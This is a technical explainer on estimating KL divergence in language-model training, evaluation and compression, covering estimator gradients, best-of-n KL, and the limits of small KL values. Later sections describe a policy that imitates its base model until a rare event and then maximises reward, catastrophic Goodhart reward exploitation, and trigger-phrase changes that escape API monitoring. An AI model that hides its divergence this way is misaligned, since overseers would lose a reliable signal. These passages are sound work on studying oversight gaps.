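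| Estimator | Derivative in the loss | Training settles at | Derivative in the reward | Training settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 100% heads | 1.79 | 90% heads |
| k2 | 1.79 | 90% heads | −0.88 | 100% heads |
| k3 | 3.33 | 84% heads | −1.54 | 100% heads |

Where an entry is negative, the penalty moves p further from the reference. k2 and k3 are large for any outcome whose probability has changed a lot, whether it rose or fell. At 90% heads, k3 is much larger for tails than for heads because tails has become too rare. Subtracting k3 from the reward therefore penalises tails more than heads and makes tails even rarer.

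In the loss, k3 does pull p back towards q, but with the wrong strength. Suppose an outcome has probability one half under p and one in a million under the reference q. The correct derivative with respect to that outcome's probability under p is 13.8, but k3 gives 2.0. As the reference probability falls further, the correct derivative grows without limit while k3's stays at 2. So k3 in the loss only weakly restrains outputs that the reference almost never produces.

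### Single tokens and whole sequences

Training code usually applies these estimators to each token and sums the results. By the chain rule, the values add up to the right total, but the gradients may not, because each token also affects which prefixes come later.

In the two-flip example from the first section, the first flip uses the 90% and 60% coins, and the models disagree about the second flip only after tails, by 1.614 nats. Making tails more common brings the first flip closer to the reference but makes the disagreement on the second more frequent. The derivative of the total KL with respect to the first coin's probability of heads is therefore 1.792 − 1.614 = 0.177. A token-level gradient leaves out the effect on the second flip and gives 1.792, which is about ten times too large. If training could change only the first flip, the total KL would be lowest at 88% heads, but the token-level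 gradient would move the coin to 60%.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, write the two gradients side by side. With L_t as the log-ratio of token t,

$$\text{sequence level: }\;\mathbf{E}_p\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}L_s\Big)\nabla\log p(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})\Big],$$

$$\text{token level: }\;\mathbf{E}_p\Big[\sum_t L_t\,\nabla\log p(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})\Big].$$

The sequence-level version penalises each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. We get it by putting k1 for the whole sequence in the reward, or by differentiating k2 computed from the whole sequence's log-ratio. Differentiating k2 separately for each token gives the token-level version. Differentiating k3 for each token gives the gradient of the opposite next-token divergence, averaged over prefixes from p. This is not quite the gradient of KL(q||p) between whole sequences, because that gradient averages over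 prefixes from q.

Exact sums over the vocabulary don't solve this problem, because automatic differentiation of the Rao-Blackwellized estimate still omits each token's effect on later prefixes. Amini and colleagues derive a separate gradient formula that includes this effect.

### Training runs with k1 and k3

Both placements are common. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used k1, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that InstructGPT added the penalty to the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) says that DeepSeekMath uses k3. DeepSeekMath introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular RL method that compares several answers to the same prompt and puts k3 in the loss.

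Shah and colleagues first tested the placements on a small model of binary sequences with a known KL gradient. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, only k1 in the reward had a low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH's 7,500 training problems, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. For the main results, they sampled each batch of answers from the current model.

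| Placement | Result |
|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |
| k1 in the reward | Stable, with the better test scores |

These results fit the derivatives for the coin. When training with k1 in the loss was stable, the model performed about as well as one trained without a penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that the zero-average term caused the instability by adding noise. They attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to high bias and variance. Judging from the coin, part of that bias seems to have pushed the models away from the reference.

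At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward beat using k3 in the loss. For Qwen, the relative improvement (not percentage points) averaged 6.2% on two sets of maths problems and was 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the corresponding gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. In a shorter Qwen run, adding k3 to both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing term, also beat using k3 in the loss alone.

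Test scores are only indirect evidence of how well a penalty controls the KL. Larger values of β consistently lowered scores, and in a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without any penalty did best. A penalty can therefore raise the score by constraining the model less. The same β also gives k1 and k3 different strengths, as in the coin example, where their derivatives are 1.79 and 3.33. When Shah and colleagues measured KL(q||p) during training, it stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as we would expect from k3's gradient, but they say this doesn't explain the difference in scores.

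The penalty was more useful when training reused old samples. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, using answers generated up to 20 updates earlier. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although none of these four placements gives an unbiased gradient with old samples.

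### A case where k2 did best

Shah and colleagues left out k2, but Ou, Han and colleagues compared all three estimators on a diffusion language model in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025). Such a model has no next-token probabilities, so they replaced the log-probability of the whole answer with its evidence lower bound and computed each estimator once per answer.

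On Sudoku puzzles, reward stayed low throughout training with k3. With k1 it rose at first, then fluctuated and fell to zero. Training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward. Ou and colleagues attribute k3's poor result to its exponential term. If a whole answer is 20 nats less likely under the trained model than under the reference, k3 is about 485 million, while k2 is 200. Log-ratios for single tokens are usually much smaller, which may be why k3 was stable in Shah and colleagues' runs.

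The comparison covers only one task, and the lower bound makes even k2's gradient approximate. Still, it shows that k3, which was found to be stable in the loss for token-level penalties on autoregressive models, may not be stable elsewhere.

### Repairing k3

DeepSeek popularized k3 but has since changed it, reporting in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the original made training unstable. The instability comes from sampled tokens that are much less likely under the current model p than under the reference q. For a token with probability 0.0001 under p and 0.1 under q, the gradient of k3 multiplies ∇log p by 1 − q/p = −999. The correct multiplier is log(p/q) ≈ −6.9.

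The fix is to multiply k3 by p(x)/p_old(x), where p_old is the version of the model that generated the token. This ratio is the usual correction for old samples, but it also repairs the gradient when the samples are fresh. Its value is then 1, but its gradient is ∇log p, so differentiating the product adds the missing term:

$$\nabla\Big(\frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}\,k_3\Big)=k_3\,\nabla\log p+\Big(1-\frac qp\Big)\nabla\log p=L\,\nabla\log p.$$

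The q/p terms cancel for every sampled token, leaving the same gradient as k2. Zhang and Ba construct a similar correction for k1, which also gives L∇log p. With fresh samples, the three estimators have identical token-level gradients when correctly implemented, so k3's lower variance as an estimate of small divergences no longer matters. The correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* applies to each token given its prefix, so it doesn't include the token's effect on later prefixes.

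The importance ratio has to multiply the right log-ratio. Amini and colleagues point out that a common implementation of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another RL method, multiplies it by log(p_old/q) instead of log(p/q). The average is then KL(p||q) − KL(p||p_old). If p_old lands heads 80% of the time, p 90% and q 60%, the average is 0.190 nats instead of 0.226. PPO separately limits how far p moves from p_old, so training still restrains the missing term, but reporting this average as the KL from the reference understates it.

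### Top-k sums and moving references

Zhang and Ba also found a gradient error in the unbiased top-k estimate, which sums exactly over the top k tokens and samples from the rest. The derivative of p log(p/q) is log(p/q)∇p + ∇p, and the extra ∇p terms cancel only when summed over the whole vocabulary. The exact sum includes these terms for the top k tokens, but the sampled part, in its usual form, omits them for the rest. The penalty then moves probability from the top k tokens to the rest of the vocabulary, even when p equals q. Zhang and Ba remove this bias by subtracting a term whose value is always zero but whose gradient cancels the remaining ∇p terms.

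They tested the methods by training a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. In every row except the first, the reference is a moving average of the model's recent weights. The top-k rows use k = 32.

| Penalty | Average score on seven datasets |
|---|---|
| k3, fixed reference (standard GRPO) | 31.2% |
| k3, moving reference | 34.8% |
| Top-k KL(p\|\|q) | 36.4% |
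| Top-k KL(p\|\|q), plus a term that spreads probability beyond the top k | 42.5% |
| Top-k KL(q\|\|p) | 42.3% |

The method in the fourth row adds back a version of the bias that Zhang and Ba had removed, and it scores 6 points higher than the unbiased gradient in the third. Spreading out the probabilities probably helps the model keep exploring different answers. The opposite divergence, KL(q||p), did almost as well and kept the next-token distributions more varied for most of training. For KL(q||p), dropping the sampled tail changed the average by only 0.1 points. A correct gradient therefore doesn't guarantee the best score, because the stated objective may not be the best one for the task.

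Zhang and Ba recommend token-level penalties in the loss for long reasoning tasks, while Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward, which is a sequence-level penalty. The evidence for either as a general rule is thin. Zhang and Ba's main sequence-level comparison is WARP, which scored 10.6% on the search task but differs from GRPO in more than its penalty. Shah and colleagues' main experiments capped answers at 1,024 tokens. The sequence-level gradient gets noisier in longer answers because each token's gradient includes the log-ratios of more later tokens. This noise is a practical reason to accept the token-level error, but the token-level gradient is still incorrect for the sequence-level KL.

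If the reference is also updated during training to follow the model, the KL between them can stay small while both move far from the starting model. A developer who wants to report the total change needs to estimate the KL between the trained model and the starting model separately.

### Less noise in the same gradient

Amini and colleagues compared two unbiased estimates of the sequence-level KL gradient to test whether the less noisy one improves training. They again used the GPT-2 film-review model, this time training it with RL and using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. One set of runs estimated the KL gradient from sampled log-ratios, as k1 in the reward does, and the other used their Rao-Blackwellized formula.

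Over five repeated runs, the reward and the KL varied widely with the sampled gradient and much less with the Rao-Blackwellized one. Amini and colleagues then trained 18 models with each method, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and picked out the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The Rao-Blackwellized method produced 76% of these, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. If the methods were equally good, each would produce about half. Both shares were statistically significant in a permutation test, which compares the result with random relabellings of the models.

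This is good evidence for one small model and one task. The theory adds less support than it seems to. Amini and colleagues state a theorem that the Rao-Blackwellized gradient never has a larger average squared error, but its proof uses the same argument as the variance theorem that Re and colleagues later refuted.

### The KL of best-of-n sampling

Developers also use KL as a budget. They plot each method's reward against its KL from the reference and prefer methods that gain more reward for the same divergence. One of the methods they compare is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It involves no training, and many papers since 2020 have taken its KL from a formula:

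$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

We can derive the formula by placing all possible answers along the interval from 0 to 1, ordered from worst to best, and giving each a length equal to its probability under the reference. Drawing an answer from the reference is then the same as picking a uniformly random point u, and best-of-n keeps the largest of n such points. The largest point has density nu^{n−1}, and its KL from the uniform distribution is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n.

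But the user sees only the answer, and every point in a stretch of the interval gives the same answer. Replacing the point with the answer discards information, which can lower the KL but never raise it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula, which earlier papers had presented as exact, is only an upper bound.

Their simplest example has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. With n = 16, best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all 16 draws produce it, which happens once in 65,536 tries. The result is almost always the better answer, so the KL is very nearly ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835. At n = 1,024 it gives 5.93, while the true KL is still 0.693.

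The size of the error depends on how likely the individual answers are. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is at most 2n(n−1)δ too high. For n = 16 and long texts that each have a probability below one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. If the best answer has probability ε and nε is much larger than 1, the formula is too high by roughly ln(nε) or more, and this error grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues found large errors on real prompts with few plausible answers. When they asked Google's Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already noticeably too high at n = 20.

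They propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability ε for the answer that best-of-n selected. With s = (1−ε)^n, the chance that n draws never produce this answer, the estimate is

$$s\Big(\ln n+(n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon)-\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{\varepsilon}.$$

For very rare answers, s is close to 1 and the estimate approaches the old formula. For the two-answer example with n = 16, s is close to 0 and the estimate is 0.693. The estimate is never above the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true KL. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with the conjecture. Single estimates can vary a lot if the selected answer is sometimes common and sometimes rare, so it is better to average over repeated selections.

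The estimator assumes that no two answers have the same reward, which is false for pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose the reference model can write millions of different solutions, each very unlikely, and half of them pass a test. Best-of-16 with random tie-breaking returns a random passing solution almost every time, so the true KL is again about 0.693 nats. But every ε is tiny, so the new estimator returns about 1.835 nats, the same as the old formula.

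Ties cause no problem for a related method, which keeps drawing until an answer reaches a chosen reward. If each draw reaches that reward with probability w, the KL is exactly ln(1/w). Beirami and colleagues prove that 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of this KL, where M is the number of draws (the estimate is 0 if M = 1). Counting the draws is therefore enough to estimate the KL, without seeing any probabilities.

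On a plot of reward against KL, the old formula puts the best-of-n points too far to the right. In the two-answer example, a model trained by RL to always give the better answer is practically identical to best-of-16. Both belong at 0.693 nats, but the formula puts best-of-16 at 1.835, so RL appears to reach the same reward at less than half the divergence. Correcting the best-of-n KL may erase an apparent advantage for RL, but it can only increase one for best-of-n. Using k3 to measure the RL model's KL can add to the distortion, because an underestimate, like k3's on GPT-2, moves the RL point to the left.

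Some plots show the win rate, the chance of beating a fresh answer from the reference, with ties counting as half. The usual win-rate formula for best-of-n, n/(n+1), is also only an upper bound. If the reference gives two answers equally often and n = 16, the formula gives 94%, but the true win rate is 75%, because half the fresh answers are the better one and tie. A plot that uses the usual formulas for both KL and win rate overstates both for best-of-n, and could favour either side of the comparison.

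## Can a small KL estimate show that a model's behaviour has not shifted?

A small KL estimate is not enough to show that a model's behaviour has hardly changed, although developers usually report one for that purpose. If a developer reports that fine-tuning moved a model only 0.01 nats from its reference, the true KL may be well above that. Even if the KL is exactly 0.01 nats, a behaviour that the reference model shows once in a billion answers may have become about 800,000 times more common.

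### When the samples miss the change

Suppose a reference model q shows some harmful behaviour in one answer in a billion, and fine-tuning raises the rate to one in 1,000. Otherwise the fine-tuned model p writes the same answers as before, in the same proportions. Answers with the behaviour then have a log-ratio of ln(10^−3/10^−9) = 13.816, and all others have ln 0.999 = −0.001, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.001\times 13.816-0.999\times 0.001=0.0128\text{ nats}.$$

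The developer samples 500 answers from p and averages their log-ratios. In 61% of such runs, no answer shows the behaviour and the estimate is about −0.001. If one answer shows it, the estimate is about 0.027, twice the true value of 0.0128. No run of 500 answers can give an estimate close to the true value, however many of them show the behaviour. The developer would need about 116,000 answers to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true value.

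If the behaviour never appears in the sample, the results give little warning that it was missed. All 500 log-ratios are the same, so the measured standard error is zero. The negative estimate might make the developer suspicious, but the k3 estimator, which is never negative, would return 0.0000005. In a real comparison, other differences between the models would make the log-ratios vary, but that variation would not reflect the missed behaviour.

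The Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which sums exactly over the next token at each sampled prefix, sometimes solves the problem. If the behaviour always begins with a token that never begins an ordinary answer, the first-token distributions contain the whole difference. A single sample then gives 0.0128 nats.

A small KL estimate can miss a change that follows a rare prefix. Suppose models p and q are identical except after a certain opening, which both write in one answer in 1,000. After it, p always goes on to the harmful behaviour, while q does so once in a million times. The true KL is 0.0138 nats, but the estimate is exactly zero unless the sample contains the opening, and 61% of samples of 500 answers don't.

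### What an exact KL allows

Now suppose the developer somehow knows the exact KL. Sorting answers into those that show the behaviour and those that don't discards information, so the KL between the two groups' probabilities can't exceed the total. If the behaviour has probability a under p and b under q,

$$a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\le \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The largest a that satisfies this inequality is a cap on how common the behaviour can have become:

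| KL(p\|\|q) | b = 1 in a billion | b = 1 in a million | b = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 nats | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 1 nat | 5.9% | 9.5% | 22% |

This guarantee is much tighter than Pinsker's inequality, which allows an increase of 7 percentage points at 0.01 nats. It shows that a rare behaviour has not become common. Whether 0.08% is acceptable depends on the behaviour and on how many people use the model. With 10 million answers a day, the behaviour could go from once every 100 days to 8,000 times a day.

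For a fixed KL, the cap falls only slowly as the behaviour gets rarer under the reference. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that it shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(1/b). Under a fixed limit on the chi-squared divergence (here without the factor of one half that Feng and Fu use), the cap shrinks in proportion to √b. When b is one in a billion, a KL of 0.01 allows a rate of 800 in a million, while a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 allows only about 3 in a million.

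KL in the opposite direction gives a weaker guarantee. If KL(q||p) is 0.01 nats, p may show a behaviour in up to 1% of answers, however rare it was in q. KL(q||p) is an average over answers from q, which hardly ever contain the behaviour, so it reflects only the slight fall in the probability of everything else.

The cap also assumes that the KL covers whole answers to a single prompt. If 0.01 nats is an average per token, the KL over 1,000-token answers is 10 nats, and a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the reference could have become certain. Similarly, a mean of 0.01 nats over 1,000 prompts may consist of 10 nats on one prompt and zero on all the others.

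A model could concentrate its divergence in rare episodes as a strategy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a policy that imitates the base model until something unprecedented happens, then starts to maximise its reward. By the chain rule, the policy adds no KL while it imitates. If the event occurs once in 1,000 episodes, a total KL of 0.01 nats allows a divergence of 10 nats after the event. The paper proves, for an idealised setting, that the KL constraint becomes weak after such events.

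### Rare answers with enormous rewards

KL limits how often a behaviour occurs, but not how much difference each occurrence makes. This matters for RL with a KL penalty, where the reward is usually a proxy equal to an answer's true usefulness plus some error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL from the reference model as small as we like. Heavy-tailed means the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

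The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold t, and multiply the probabilities of all answers with rewards above t by the same factor, so that their total becomes c/t. Scale the other answers down to compensate. The boosted answers add at least t × c/t = c to the average reward, and the cost is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac ct\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P_q(\text{reward}>t)}.$$

Suppose the original model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and a policy raises the total probability of answers with rewards above some threshold to 10 divided by that threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, that probability is 1% and the KL is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the KL is only 0.0003 nats, but the average reward still rises by at least 10. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, both policies would have a KL of about 10 nats.

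This higher reward may not reflect any increase in true usefulness. If true usefulness is light-tailed, its average can barely change when the KL is close to zero, so nearly all of the gain must come from the error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. These policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow without limit during training. A bounded reward prevents the problem. With rewards between 0 and 1, as in pass-or-fail maths training, the average reward can't change by more than the total variation distance, which is at most 0.07 at a KL of 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if usefulness and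 error are light-tailed and independent, and usefulness is unbounded, weakening the penalty makes average usefulness grow without limit. But they doubt that usefulness and error are independent in practice.

Their experiments found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, although one set of plots was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat and gain only about 0.026 in reward. This is evidence against the exploit for these reward models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and other rewards, such as trading profit, can be heavy-tailed.

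### Measuring the behaviour directly

A developer worried about a particular behaviour can look for it in the model's answers instead of inferring its rate from KL. If the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 answers, 3,000 samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one case, whereas estimating the KL in the first example takes 116,000.

Safety tests often take only one answer per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

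Since drawing 10,000 samples per request takes a lot of compute, Angell and colleagues estimate the rates by importance sampling. They add a "steering vector" to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from this unsafe version and reweight its harmful answers. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can let the original model finish each answer or mix the two models' next-token probabilities. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times as many samples.

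A rate of harmful answers measured for one wording of a request may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one request, the most effective paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A KL estimate is also an average over a particular set of prompts, so a small value may not hold for other wordings.

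The method needs the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful. The judge's mistakes matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true rate of harmful answers is one in a million, the estimated rate will be about a hundred times too high.

Other work has estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, so far only on small models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the sampling model's weights instead of steering its activations, and don't need initial examples of the event. They tested the method on more than 300 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. For one family of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain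 sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, so a true rate of 1 in 100 million could come out as 1 in 10 million.

An importance sampler can also fail without any obvious sign if it produces only some forms of the behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a billion labelled responses from a small Qwen model. The responses include real examples of behaviours with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and a good sampler should produce the same mix of examples. No method tested both used little compute and reproduced that mix. Prompting and steering used little compute but stopped improving while still far from the true mix. Fine-tuning on real examples got closer, but collecting them required the sampling that the method was supposed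 to avoid. The paper also notes that a divergence estimated from a sampler's own outputs can miss regions the sampler rarely visits, which is the problem with the 500 answers in the first example.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study a different source of rarity, the random choice of input. The model always picks its top token, and they estimate how often a random input makes it pick a particular one. At probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, methods that search over inputs often found no case and returned zero, while the best earlier alternative tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased and often did better when errors in both directions counted equally. The earlier alternative did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, so someone deciding whether a model is safe to release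 may reasonably prefer it.

All these methods require the behaviour to be defined in advance. KL is still worth reporting because any change in the output distribution makes it positive, including changes nobody has defined. But a value near zero can't replace a search for the behaviours that would do the most harm.

### Which contexts did the average include?

In the examples so far, the sampled answers came from p, as the definition of KL requires. Many published figures come from fixed text instead. Both models read the same passage, and a program computes the exact next-token divergence at each position and averages the results:

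$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\big),\qquad x\text{ from the text}.$$

This procedure, called teacher forcing, takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But it weights each prefix by how often it appears in the text, not by how often the model generates it.

Suppose two models both start with the token "b" 10% of the time. After "b", p gives a certain next token a probability of 0.99 and q gives it 0.01. After every other start, the models agree. The divergence after "b" is 4.50 nats, so the true KL is 0.1 × 4.50 = 0.45 nats. If no passage in the text used for the estimate starts with "b", the measured KL is zero, and adding more text of the same kind won't change that. If every passage starts with "b", the measured divergence at the second token is 4.50 nats, ten times the true value.

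Weighting contexts by how often they occur in the text is right for some purposes. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) feeds both models the correct amino-acid sequence and compares their predictions for the next amino acid. Those contexts are the relevant ones if researchers only use the models to score known proteins, but models used to design new proteins will also continue from prefixes they generated themselves.

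Some comparisons cover only one token position per prompt. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares an original model and its compressed copy over the whole vocabulary, but only for the first token after the prompt. That suits multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. For a longer answer, it gives only the first term of the chain-rule sum, and two models can start with "The" equally often and then continue differently.

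### Compressed models

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. For a popular model, volunteers may publish hundreds of quantized copies, and users often choose between them by their KL from the original on a fixed text. *SHq* (2026), for example, uses the first 500,000 evaluation tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. It gets error bars by resampling 245 windows of this text, and disregards differences of less than about 3% between single configurations. These precautions account for chance differences between similar pages, but they don't measure changes in the model's behaviour in a chat or a coding session.

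Truncation can hide a change in a rare token's probability even when the text includes the context where the change occurs. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) sums p log(p/q) over only the original model's ten most probable tokens, without rescaling the probabilities, so the result isn't a KL divergence and can be negative. As with other top-k shortcuts, a rare token outside the ten can become far more common while the sum barely changes.

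The paper's main measure, 1 minus the total variation distance at each token, is easier to interpret. It is the highest possible chance that the two models pick the same token if we couple their random choices. If it were 99% at every position, the coupled models would write the same 100 tokens only 37% of the time.

Rounding errors can make a small KL look even smaller. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with quantized copies on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text from WikiText-2. In 16-bit arithmetic with PyTorch's default averaging, the reported KL to an 8-bit copy ranged from 0 to 58% of the true value, depending on how many rows the program processed per call, because the average was too small for the number format to represent. A different method of computing the KL from the models' raw outputs (logits) kept the variation below 0.5%. PyTorch's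 function was least reliable for the copies closest to the original, where a user is most likely to find a tiny KL reassuring.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether KL predicts how well compressed models perform. It measures KL on WikiText for 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, and tests each copy on coding, maths, tool use and instruction following. Across all copies, the rank correlation between KL and the average score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among copies close to the original, it was 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral.

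The correlation collapses in the near-original group partly because that group was defined as the copies below a KL cutoff chosen so that the correlation was no longer significant. The groups are also small. With 17 Qwen copies, the data would be compatible with a true correlation of −0.4. However, the result was the same for 14 ways of measuring the difference, including KL on a held-out set of responses instead of Wikipedia text.

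A compressed copy of a model can get a question wrong that the original got right, or the reverse. If 60 of 1,000 answers change, 30 in each direction, the score stays the same. Among near-original copies, KL had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed results for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, but only a weak and inconsistent relation to whether those changes were for better or worse. KL was therefore useful for measuring how much these models' behaviour changed, but not for judging whether it improved.

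KL did not predict correctness well on individual prompts. On a coding benchmark, the KL on answers that failed was only 8% to 22% higher than on answers that passed. When exactly one of two copies of the model solved a problem, the copy with the lower KL was the correct one 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The near-original group isn't close by the cap's standard either. For Qwen, it includes copies with a divergence of up to 0.064 nats per token, which would add up to 64 nats over a 1,000-token answer. Nikolić and colleagues also average under the original model, which gives the weaker guarantee. Even at a single position, a copy with a divergence of 0.064 nats can give 6% probability to a token that the original almost never picks.

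### Changed models behind an API

Users of a model behind an API often want to know whether the provider has changed it. Few can compute a KL divergence, because they don't have the weights and usually don't have the full probabilities either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler comparison. The method repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and records the log-probabilities returned for the most likely first tokens of the reply. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method averages them and uses a permutation test to check whether the averages have changed.

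This was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning, because most updates slightly alter all of a model's weights and therefore its probabilities on almost any prompt. The method beat two much more expensive ones overall, though all three had trouble with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months.

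A positive result shows that something changed, but the change could be in the graphics card the model runs on or in the model's personality. A negative result is even harder to interpret, because the reply to "x" may not change at all if a developer adds a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger phrase.

For services that return only text, whether a change can be detected depends heavily on the prompt. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied, and set the sampling temperature close to zero. Suppose the temperature is 0.001 and an update raises one of two tied logits by 0.01. The odds go from even to about 22,000 to 1, so a few replies reveal the change. If one token's logit had been higher by 1, the model would have picked that token every time, both before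 and after the update. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the same update to the tied tokens has a KL of about 0.00001 nats.

They tested 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods. Such a test can detect changes too small for users to notice. But it could miss a large change on other prompts, just as a KL estimate could if it were computed on the wrong text.

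In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded some of Claude's responses. They affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If 84% of a service's answers still come from the original model, the KL from the original to the service can't exceed ln(1/0.84), or about 0.17 nats, however bad the other answers are.

### A published scale of KL values

A KL of 0.1 would be easier to interpret if we knew what values are typical. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared many models on the same 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They report these medians:

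| Comparison | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Same model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Two random models | 2.2 |

The units hide how large these values are. The texts average 972 bytes, so 0.44 bits per byte is about 297 nats per text.

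The values are also not direct estimates of KL. Kishino and colleagues take half the variance of the log-ratios across texts, which is k2 computed on fixed text after subtracting the average log-ratio. With samples from either model, this gives the right answer for Gaussians that differ only in their means. But at 297 nats the log-ratios have a standard deviation of about 24 nats, and the approximation is not guaranteed to hold for language models that far apart. Subtracting the average can also hide a real difference. If a copy made all 10,000 texts e^10 times less likely, its estimated distance from the original would be zero.

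Such a scale carries over poorly between methods. Nikolić and colleagues' near-original limit of 0.064 nats per token is 0.023 bits per byte, if a token is about four bytes. The 8-bit median in the table is about 19 times that limit, even though 8-bit copies should be closer to the original than their Qwen copies, which all use just over 6 bits per weight or less. The two studies used different models, compression methods, texts and formulas, so a value from one can't be placed on the other's scale.

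Kishino and colleagues checked whether the choice of texts matters within the Pile. For checkpoints of one model, the values from a second random set of 10,000 texts correlated at 0.99 with those from the first. They didn't test other kinds of text, such as chats.

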